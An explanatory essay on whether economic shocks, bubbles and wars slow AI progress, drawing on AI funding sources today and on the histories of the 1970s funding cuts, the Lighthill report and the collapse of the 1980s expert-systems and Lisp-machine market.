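# Do recessions, financial bubbles or wars slow AI progress? Evidence from the AI winters and other technologies

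## How money and supplies become AI progress, and how a shock could interrupt them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that aims to build systems that understand language, learn, reason and solve problems. For most of its history it was a small academic field. It is now an industry that buys enough chips, electricity and expert labour to show up in national economic statistics, so a recession, a stock-market crash or a war could in principle slow it down. Funding for AI has fallen sharply before, in periods known as AI winters, and the field took about two decades to regain its standing after the second. But the internet kept spreading after the crash of 2000 ruined many of the companies that had built it.

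### What counts as progress

AI progress means growth in what the best AI systems can do. People often confuse it with the cost of using AI or the number of people and firms that use it. A shock can move the three in different directions. A glut of unwanted chips after a crash would make existing AI cheaper to run, even if nobody was paying to train better systems. Adoption also changes at its own pace. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that in the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion, the field's main commercial successes were hidden inside larger software systems.

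Capability is the hardest of the three to measure, because most tests can show which of two systems is better but not how many times better. The time horizon at least has a natural unit, which is skilled-human working time. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals to do most of its tasks and times them. It then runs an AI system on each task six times, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than the system's speed. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic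 scoring, and AI does worse on messier jobs. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Researchers can measure how quickly AI is getting cheaper by tracking the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. The measured rate still depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold a year on another.

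### What goes in

Four inputs go into an AI system: compute, data, labour and algorithms. Compute is the computing power developers use to train, test and run the system, and data is the material it learns from. Researchers and engineers supply the labour, and their discoveries accumulate as algorithms, the methods that turn compute and data into a working system. A better algorithm gets the same result from less compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds a newer input, coding agents, AI programs that write and run software with little supervision.

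Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats growth in compute as the key to AI progress, with algorithms and data also important. Recent evidence suggests that progress can also speed up for other reasons. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it.

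Progress still depends on money. Anthropic's spending on compute was still rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*; METR said only that compute growth had not sped up. The AI that helps with research also runs on chips. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. A laboratory short of compute would lose some of its research help along with its training runs.

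### Who pays

In the 1960s and 1970s, a few government offices paid for nearly all AI research. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh repeats the estimate that ARPA, the US military's research agency (later DARPA), outspent the rest of the world combined on AI, with most of the money going to two universities. The field had no obvious product to attract other backers, so a single law or hostile review could threaten much of its funding.

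The largest funders today are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, showed that they long paid for construction out of their own profits and carried less debt than other firms. Their construction spending has since outgrown those profits. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites projections that the capital expenditure of these four and Oracle (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) would pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

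Company cash, investors' equity and government money don't cover the full cost of building AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *AI's $3 Trillion Build-Out Spurs Debt Boom and Creates New Risk* (2026), and debt fills the gap. Hyperscalers sell bonds and also borrow indirectly, as BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) explains. A hyperscaler and outside investors create a separate company, which borrows to build or buy a data centre. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the company uses the rent to repay its lenders. Most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's own books, though it may have guaranteed some of it. Neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing capacity, depend on loans far more than hyperscalers do. Only two of the ten publicly traded neoclouds make a profit, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors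 nervous* (2026).

Money also comes from several other sources. Venture capitalists fund start-ups in exchange for a share of ownership, and Wu (2025), in *Caution and Opportunity*, reports that AI companies received more than half of venture capital investment in 2025. Established firms can sell new shares. Aldasoro and colleagues thought this a costly way to pay for long projects, but in October 2026 Meta announced that it would raise $95 billion this way. The investment firm Blackstone has sought money for a new data-centre company from sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, according to CommercialSearch's *Who's Funding the Data Center Boom?* Governments also contribute directly, for example through American subsidies for chip factories.

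AI now has so many funders that no single official could cut off its funding, the way one might have in 1973. But these funders are less independent than they look. If investors came to expect lower profits from AI, share prices would fall, borrowing would cost more and venture investors would hesitate, all at about the same time.

### Five routes from a shock to the technology

A recession is a broad fall in economic output and employment that lasts more than a few months. Most people accept the dates for American recessions set by the NBER, a research body. Its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* stresses that "recession" refers to the direction of change, so a recession can end before the economy has recovered. The one that began after December 2007 ended in June 2009, but employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014. The NBER has taken four to twelve months to announce that a recession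 had begun.

A financial bubble is a rise in asset prices far beyond what later earnings justify, followed by a crash. Nobody can be sure of a bubble while prices are still rising, because those later earnings aren't yet known. A crash can help cause a recession. Aldasoro and colleagues compared earlier investment booms in mining, oil, property and technology, and found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after the booms ended.

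Recessions, crashes and wars can reach AI by five routes:

1. Less capital. In October 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres, as The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026) reported.
2. Weaker customer demand. In the late 1980s the makers of expensive computers designed for AI programs lost their market to general-purpose workstations, in the account of the National Research Council.
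3. Interrupted supply of chips or energy. AI companies depend heavily on Nvidia's chips and on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes them, so a blockade of Taiwan could stop deliveries whatever buyers were willing to pay.
4. People moving to other work. When ARPA's money for a robot project in California ran out, the researcher Peter Hart turned to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.
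5. A change in political priorities. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the military to basic research with a direct military use.

Some of these can also help AI. Fear of Japanese competition brought a lot of public money into American AI in the early 1980s, and a war could plausibly do the same. Hart moved away from robots but stayed in AI, so counting abandoned projects would overstate that loss.

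### Outside shocks and disappointment

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. The phrase dates from 1984, when AI was booming. At the field's main American conference that year, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which a large military AI programme failed, start-ups went under, big companies lost interest and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. His scenario began with AI failing to do what its promoters had promised, and it didn't require a recession or a war.

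AI winters are imperfect evidence of what a downturn would do to AI progress. A war or recession can take money from good and bad projects alike, so it is a fairly direct test of how much the money mattered. After a disappointment, funders leave because the methods do not work well enough, and many of those methods would have kept failing with full budgets. The weak methods therefore cause both the cut and some of the slow progress that follows it.

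Real episodes mix the two. DARPA's AI projects of the 1980s mostly fell short of their goals, but Haigh notes that the Reagan administration's budget cuts also contributed to the retreat. A burst bubble is also hard to classify, because investors can be badly wrong about profits even when the technology works as its engineers promised.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what AI would have been like in 1980 without the funding cuts of the 1970s. One alternative is to compare progress before and after a shock, which assumes that the earlier period was normal. Infobae reported that even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only estimate the true speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, and cautioned that progress in the earlier years might have been unusually slow. Another alternative is to compare AI with a similar technology over the same years. Haigh compares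 expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both had prize-winning research behind them, and start-ups with university ties sold both. The database companies thrived while the expert-systems market collapsed, which suggests that the problem lay more with expert systems than with the economy.

Slower growth is also easy to mistake for a fall. Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 10 hours. If horizons double every four months, the best system a year later will have a horizon of 80 hours. If a shock stretches the doubling time to eight months, the horizon will be about 28 hours. That is nearly three times the starting point, but six months behind the faster path, which would have reached 28 hours halfway through the year. Weak chip sales can be misread in the same way, because they still add to total computing capacity. Epoch AI found that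 the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Had buyers added only half as much that year, chipmakers would have done terribly, but capacity would still have grown about 1.8-fold.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argues that a cut in compute investment might take a couple of years to slow AI progress, because past spending has already locked in much of the coming growth in compute. He was replying to a reader of his newsletter who thought a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, since AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot, but said new advances might bring investors back before the cut took effect. The reader then considered a lasting downward spiral less likely. Todd also said he found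 it less plausible than he once had that shares could crash without investment falling much, now that so much of the building is funded by debt.

Research takes even longer to show results. Work that DARPA funded in the 1960s and 1970s was proving its commercial value in the 1990s, so apparent progress in one decade can depend on funding from an earlier one, and the damage from a cut can stay hidden just as long. A count of "AI" projects during the second winter would also understate research activity, because much of the work behind today's AI continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

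For each episode, we need to establish what the shock cut, how long the cut lasted, and what happened to the technology during the cut and in the years after. We also need to assess the effects on share prices, research budgets and the technology separately.

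## The AI funding cuts of the 1960s and 1970s

Cuts to AI funding began in 1966, and they hit some kinds of research much harder than others. Popular histories often date the first AI winter later, from about 1974 to 1980, and usually attribute it to a harshly critical British report and a change of policy at the US military. An oil shock and a deep recession came in the middle of the period, so these years are also an early test of whether a bad economy slows AI.

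### Cold War money

The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 for the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. AI researchers soon needed far more money because they depended on large, expensive computers. The obvious source was the American military, whose agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, according to Communications of the ACM. The Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many people regard as the first successful AI program. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 on a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine.

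ARPA greatly expanded AI research after 1962, when it opened an office for computing research. According to the National Research Council, Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, received $2.3 million a year from ARPA and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. The AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) were well ahead of all others.

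ARPA chose these groups without competitive review and did not ask them to promise particular results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of its computing office, had taught at MIT, gave MIT a great deal of funding and later rejoined its faculty. That relationship looks too close by modern standards, though the same office backed early work on computer graphics and the internet.

AI received little money compared with the rest of military computing, but its leaders had to keep persuading the same few sponsors that a spectacular success was close. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every job in an organisation.

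### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose funding. The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation sponsored a committee called ALPAC to review progress in machine translation. ALPAC published a damning report in 1966, and American funding largely stopped. The British mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed AI a few years later, said the committee had found that enormous sums had been spent with very little useful result.

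Machine translation did eventually become useful, mostly by other methods. By 1990 the European Commission was developing a system called Systran, which conveyed the meaning of official documents reasonably well, although people had to edit the output. Lam (1990), a former civil servant looking back at the period in *Lighthill 17 years on*, credited ever larger dictionaries and conventional computing, with little help from AI. If that is right, the cut probably did less harm than it seemed to at the time, because the approaches that lost funding were not the ones that later worked. A patient funder might still have reached something like Systran sooner.

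### The Mansfield Amendment

The next setback was the Mansfield Amendment, which required defense research to have a "direct and apparent" military use. It probably dates from 1969, since the National Research Council gives both the exact day, 19 November 1969, and the statute number, Public Law 91-121. Communications of the ACM instead describes a 1973 law that barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. If Congress did act again in 1973, ARPA's managers had by then spent more than three years justifying AI research by its military value.

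Some of the military's support for basic research fell quickly after the amendment, and the Department of Defense transferred several computer science programmes to the National Science Foundation. But the Council found that ARPA's AI funding for the biggest laboratories, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, "did not cease or even diminish much". The agency did now want interim reports and tangible results, however. Part of that pressure came from inside ARPA. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, which made the spending easier for Congress and the Pentagon to question.

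The Council drew on interviews with leaders of AI research centres and on reports by the major centres. These leaders had the most reason to remember the period as a disaster, so the finding that their funding held up is more believable.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, university scientists depended mainly on the Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI projects. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for a report to help the council decide which to support, as McCarthy explained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluids and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. He finished the report in July 1972, and the council published it with replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar found from Lighthill's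 papers that he charged for 39 days' work, at a total cost of £491.40.

Historians doubt that the report was as independent as it looked. Agar shows that the council guided Lighthill early on, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was concerned about costs. Thomas Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that the report was specifically intended to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. Edinburgh had also been pressing for an American computer, the DEC-10. In Agar's account, Lighthill himself also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

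Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed text, and Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and the mind. He thought both had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped for. Category B, which he called "building robots", was meant to connect the other two and included programs that solved puzzles or played games. He found little progress in this category and no good reason to expect more.

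His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program can take any of ten actions at each step and must find a sequence that reaches a goal. With five steps there are 10⁵, or 100,000, sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second will finish in a tenth of a second. With ten steps there are 10 billion sequences, and the search takes nearly three hours. With fifteen steps it takes about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

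Programmers can avoid the combinatorial explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb that discard bad options early. If a heuristic leaves two actions at each step, a fifteen-step problem has only 32,768 sequences. But Lighthill observed that successful heuristics came from human knowledge of a particular kind of problem. He praised DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, because its makers had put in so much detailed knowledge of chemistry. The best chess programs also relied on human judgement about which positions were good, yet played only at the level of an English county club player. He saw no way to get from programs like these to a general-purpose one.

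If Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion, more money and faster computers would have done little for the general methods of the time. McCarthy later answered that AI researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning (quoted in the online encyclopedia article *AI winter*), but that doesn't show that they had a way round it. Haigh notes that when researchers applied the new mathematics of computational difficulty to their own work, they found that most of the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning belonged to classes that no method known at the time could solve without explosive growth.

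Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, had a stronger objection, which the council printed alongside the report. He said the B should stand for basic research. He argued that this work had its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and he could not see how the other two categories would flourish without it. On this view, Lighthill was judging a young science by whether it was already useful to neighbouring fields.

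An introduction to an online edition of the report says it was followed by a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, a reply to Lam, Michie called the following years an "AI winter". Lam, who had sat on a government research board, thought the report's reputation did more harm than its contents. He wrote that board members who knew little about a subject tended to wait for somebody to express a firm opinion and then agree with it, and that most of the people the report influenced had never read it.

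In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed instead that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university reorganised the work and sidelined Michie. Lighthill and Michie both had reputations to defend. *AI winter* says that AI research continued at Essex and Sussex. It also repeats the common claim that the report led to the complete dismantling of AI research in England, which is therefore an overstatement.

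The Lighthill report's effect in the United States is harder to establish. According to the National Research Council, the report prompted the Department of Defense to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme, and the panel raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money from robotics to research with a defined military mission, which hurt SRI in particular. But Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, said the report "didn't affect this country". DARPA had been under pressure to show military results since 1969, so it might well have made the same change without the report.

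### The speech-understanding programme

DARPA's speech programme is the clearest case of a funder ending a large AI project. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could follow continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow the programme with another five-year project.

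At the end of the five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it, but nobody had agreed beforehand exactly how to test the systems. Some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second stage. Licklider thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced an obviously good device.

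DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, but others continued the research. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the programme as students at Carnegie Mellon, took their statistical approach to IBM in 1975. There they built a program that recognised speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary, but it needed about an hour to decode a sentence. If a sentence takes four seconds to say, the program was about 900 times too slow for conversation. Another five years of DARPA funding might have improved the methods, but it could not have made 1970s computers that much faster. The Bakers' own company finally released a general-purpose program for continuous dictation in 1997, with a 23,000-word vocabulary.

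Lam raises the possibility that Lighthill's pessimism was self-fulfilling, because researchers who lose their funding can't prove a critic wrong. But British cuts cannot explain why speech recognition took so long. American funders kept paying for it until 1976, IBM continued after that and DARPA came back in 1984, yet Lam wrote in 1990 that no system for continuous speech had reached the market. Lighthill was still wrong to dismiss the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech as wholly wasted, since the 1997 product was based directly on work that DARPA had funded.

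### Did the recession of 1973–75 play a part?

Given the dates, the economy is unlikely to have started the cuts. ALPAC reported in 1966, in the middle of a long American expansion. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in November 1969, just before a mild recession began, and its supporters were worried about the military's power over universities. Lighthill finished his report more than a year before the oil embargo of October 1973. DARPA's speech programme continued throughout the American recession that followed, which the NBER dates from November 1973 to March 1975, and ended on schedule during the recovery.

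Lighthill did consider money, writing that a "poorer country such as Britain" could not afford to hand out research funds without open argument between scientists. But he meant that Britain had long been poorer than the United States, and the British economy was growing quickly when the report appeared.

The weak economy may still have made the cuts more damaging. Prices rose fast in the mid-1970s, so a grant fixed in dollars or pounds paid for less research each year. The British government was also so short of money that it borrowed from the International Monetary Fund in 1976, which can't have helped anyone who wanted to reverse Lighthill's verdict. The recession is therefore a plausible reason why British funding was slow to return, but there is very little evidence that it caused the original cuts, which failed promises and politics explain well enough.

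### Was there a winter at all?

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the ACM, a society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its growth sped up slightly, from about 19% a year before the Lighthill report to about 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the general spread of computing can't account for the rise. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

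Haigh attributes the gloomy memories of this period to the people who wrote its history. DARPA's large, informal contracts had gone to only a few laboratories, so any slowdown was worst there. People from those laboratories also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. In his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh adds that the seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford. Meanwhile, researchers at many other universities were building up the field without large DARPA contracts.

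The membership figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but much weaker evidence about AI progress. They count an engineer who joined to read the newsletter the same as a leading researcher like Minsky. Joining also didn't give anyone access to the expensive computers that the most ambitious research needed and only a few places had. If a handful of laboratories produced most of the advances, cutting their budgets could have slowed the field even while membership tripled. Haigh's evidence on the textbooks suggests how much AI depended on these laboratories. Some of the new members may also have been students drawn in by ARPA's earlier funding, in which case the count would reflect the funding of the 1960s.

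The National Research Council's finding that the three largest university programmes kept most of their DARPA money is better support for Haigh's position. Together with the membership figures, it suggests that the United States had no AI winter in the 1970s, if that means a sharp fall in both funding and interest. Machine translation, robotics and speech each had their own bad few years. Britain came much closer to a winter, and an American society's membership figures can't disprove the recollections of people who worked in Britain.

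AI kept improving in the areas that funders still liked. Between 1972 and 1980, Stanford researchers developed MYCIN, a program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections, and other groups reused its design for the expert systems of the 1980s. Losses are most likely in the open-ended research that Sutherland had defended, but they are also hardest to measure there because nobody can list the discoveries that unfunded projects would have produced. Large-scale British funding returned in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, which the government started in response to Japan's announcement of an ambitious computing project.

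## The collapse of the expert-systems boom after 1987

AI first became an industry in the 1980s. Its main product was the expert system, which companies and governments spent heavily on until the market collapsed late in the decade. "The AI winter" usually means the slump that followed, which lasted about two decades. Unlike the cuts of the 1970s, it reduced both funding and interest across the United States. Federal budget cuts, a stock-market crash and a recession all began within five years of one another, so the order of events gives some idea of how much each contributed to the slump.

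### How an expert system worked

An expert system consists mainly of a list of if-then rules and an inference engine, the program that works out which rules apply to a given case. The best-known example was XCON, which checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could order DEC's VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and somebody had to make sure each combination was complete and would work. DEC tried to write a conventional program for this and failed, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built XCON.

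XCON started from the parts in the customer's order. Suppose one rule required a controller for every disk drive. If an order had a drive but no controller, the engine would add one. The new part might then trigger a second rule, about power or cabinet space, and the engine would continue until no more rules applied.

A "knowledge engineer" wrote the rules by interviewing specialists about their judgements, then tried the rules on known cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer could trace the chain of rules behind it and ask the specialist what to change. XCON had 480 rules when it was first released. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders and was right 95–98% of the time. According to Communications of the ACM, DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, though Middlesex University gives a figure of $25 million for XCON.

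But DEC kept changing its products, so it had to keep changing the rules. A 1988 case study by Bernd Neumann, cited in KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, found that XCON had grown to more than 6,200 rules and that its developers expected about half to change each year. That is about 12 changes every working day, and any of them could upset the order in which other rules applied. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

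XCON was probably still a bargain. Even if each of those people cost DEC $150,000 a year, the total would have been under $9 million. Few other companies had a problem so narrow and so expensive. Other companies bought software that was supposed to replace scarce experts, then had to hire specialists to maintain it, at wages the boom had pushed up.

### Fear of Japan

In 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build computers that could reason with knowledge and understand ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind many of the early expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for massive public investment in expert systems, and stood to gain from it because he co-founded three companies in the field.

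In response, Britain set up the Alvey programme, which covered chips and software engineering as well as AI, and the European Community started the ESPRIT research programme. In the United States, DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the initiative's cost at an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Much of that went on chips and parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors. The AI research programme received about $20 million in 1986, roughly a fifth of the money available for Strategic Computing that year.

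DARPA's plan needed both the hardware and the AI to improve. Expert systems of the early 1980s had up to about 2,000 rules and applied 50–100 a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. Better computers could supply the speed, but people still had to write the rules. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, quotes a passage from it that puts the work of writing the 475 rules of MYCIN, Stanford's medical program, at about 20 person-years. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years.

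DARPA therefore paid two start-ups, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to create a general tool that would make expert systems much easier to build. Feigenbaum had helped to found Teknowledge and sat on IntelliCorp's board. IntelliCorp's first contract was worth about $1.3 million and Teknowledge's about $1.8 million. Roland and Shiman found it remarkable that DARPA gave such a difficult job to two inexperienced companies, and even more remarkable that theirs were the best proposals it received. Neither company built the tool. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with research prototypes but no commercial revolution, so the Japanese threat that had prompted this spending was largely imaginary.

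### The end of the Lisp machine

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a flexible language that needed a lot of memory and ran slowly on the shared computers of the 1970s. Researchers at MIT designed a computer for it, and two companies grew out of their work. The larger was Symbolics, founded in 1980. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues interviewed its founders and staff for *Symbolics, Inc* and concluded that these people had designed machines for users like themselves, adding every feature they could think of and worrying little about cost.

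Selling specialized Lisp machines worked while no other computers ran Lisp well. By the mid-1980s, however, general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems ran it well enough. In 1988 Symbolics, a maker of Lisp machines, charged between $36,000 and $125,000 for its main series. Sun's prices began at $14,000, and its computers could do many other jobs. Symbolics was also running out of customers. Harvey Newquist, who edited an AI industry newsletter, estimated that year that the world had about 7,000 Lisp machines and suggested that it might have fewer experienced Lisp programmers than machines.

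Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 fiscal year to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Its revenue from training, consulting and other services doubled over the same period, to $25.5 million, far too little to make up the difference. Under pressure from investors, the company delayed or cut work on a chip that might have let it sell cheaper machines.

The fall of the Lisp-machine makers was a disaster for Symbolics' shareholders but a much smaller loss for AI research, because researchers could now run the same kind of program on machines that cost less than half as much. It is therefore good evidence that a bubble burst, but rather poor evidence that AI progress slowed.

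### DARPA changes course

The Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-ton robot built by the defence company Martin Marietta, was the showpiece of Strategic Computing. Shadows, road repairs and dirt on the tarmac confused its vision system, but the vehicle was improving. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had planned itself, steering around gullies and bushes. At a formal demonstration that November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, 4 km/h faster than DARPA required.

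A panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project the next day. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but complained that they spent much of their effort "shopping" for existing techniques to get them through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the remaining targets and cancelled the project in April 1988. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. The army, which was supposed to use the vehicle, had shown little interest in it.

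By then DARPA's computing office had a new director, Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University. Schwartz thought AI was possible, but that nobody yet had the right ideas and money could not produce them on demand. He compared the attempt to rowing to the moon, which would fail however many rowers DARPA hired. Before taking the job, he had written that expert systems succeeded through clever programming rather than any general principle of intelligence.

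Schwartz cut the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. He shifted as much money as he could to parallel computers, which he thought were advancing much faster. Strategic Computing gradually turned into a programme for high-performance computing, and its name disappeared from DARPA's budget in 1993.

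Researchers at Carnegie Mellon felt that Schwartz had made up his mind before he arrived. They showed him measurements of their progress in speech, language and driving, and he told them that he saw no new ideas. He was unfair to the speech researchers, whose methods later worked, but he was probably right about expert systems. Cyc, a project to write down everyday human knowledge as rules, began in the mid-1980s with money from an industrial consortium and has continued ever since. It now has about 30 million rules, a thousand times DARPA's target, but has not become the self-teaching system that its founder, Doug Lenat, hoped for. This suggests that a lack of patient funding was not the only problem with hand-written rules.

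### The crash, the budget cuts and the recession

Symbolics was in trouble well before the stock market crashed on 19 October 1987. It lost money in the last quarter of 1986 and laid off 160 people, blaming weak orders, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Symbolics Lays Off 40 Workers in Chatsworth*. In the quarter that ended on 4 October 1987, two weeks before the crash, Symbolics lost another $4.5 million on revenue of $24 million, according to the same newspaper's *Symbolics to Lay Off About 30 Workers in Chatsworth* (1988).

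Revenue in the next quarter, which included the crash, was almost the same, at $23.8 million. It then dropped to about $17.4 million in early 1988, judging by the nine-month total that KubeDojo cites. The crash may have caused part of that drop by frightening customers. But Symbolics' board had just forced out the chairman and the chief operating officer, who had been fighting over the company's direction, and Sun's machines were still much cheaper. The crash could have done more harm to start-ups, which depend on investors' confidence, though their customers were losing interest anyway.

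There is stronger evidence that government budget cuts slowed AI. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced automatic cuts in federal spending. The combined budget of DARPA's two main computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million between January and July 1986. Carnegie Mellon had planned on as many as five robot vehicles and got one. Some of the people involved later blamed the cuts for Strategic Computing's failure to achieve more.

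Yet these cuts largely missed AI research. Strategic Computing's AI budget for 1986 fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million the following year, while its parallel-computing budget lost more than a third. Schwartz's much larger cuts to AI began when money was becoming easier to find. Strategic Computing as a whole received $132 million in 1988, its largest annual budget. Schwartz was choosing between technologies, and DARPA would probably have made the same choice with more money, though with slightly smaller cuts.

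Weaker military demand also hurt Symbolics. In early 1988 the company was suffering from slower spending by defence firms and competition from Sun and Apollo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics to Lease Space in Chatsworth to Rockwell*. Graylin and colleagues link part of its decline to the end of "Star Wars", Reagan's missile-defence programme, many of whose contractors used Lisp machines, but the programme was still contributing to DARPA's computing research in 1992. Defence contractors, like other customers, may simply have found that they could do the work on cheaper computers.

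The recession of 1990–91 came too late to have started the collapse. By then, DARPA had made its cuts and Symbolics had been shrinking for four years. Much of the computer industry was already struggling in 1989, when Wang Laboratories lost $375 million in one quarter and even Sun expected a loss, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hard Times in High Tech* (1989). The poor market probably hurt Symbolics, which filed for bankruptcy protection in January 1993 with 70 employees left.

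The economy also does not explain why the winter lasted so long. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Yet the American economy grew strongly for most of the 1990s. By the end of the decade investors were funding almost any company connected with the internet, so they could have afforded to invest in AI but did not want to.

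Thomas Haigh notes that AI funding and the number of AI publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. This suggests that the winter was partly a change of opinion among American and British funders, rather than the result of a worldwide shortage of money or ideas. This is weak evidence about AI progress, however, because more papers in one country need not mean better systems.

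### What survived

The winter hurt some methods much more than others. Schwartz increased DARPA's funding for speech recognition and started new programmes in machine learning and neural networks. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95% accuracy, though processing took ten times as long as the speech itself. By the end of Strategic Computing in 1993, systems could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker, the programme's original goal.

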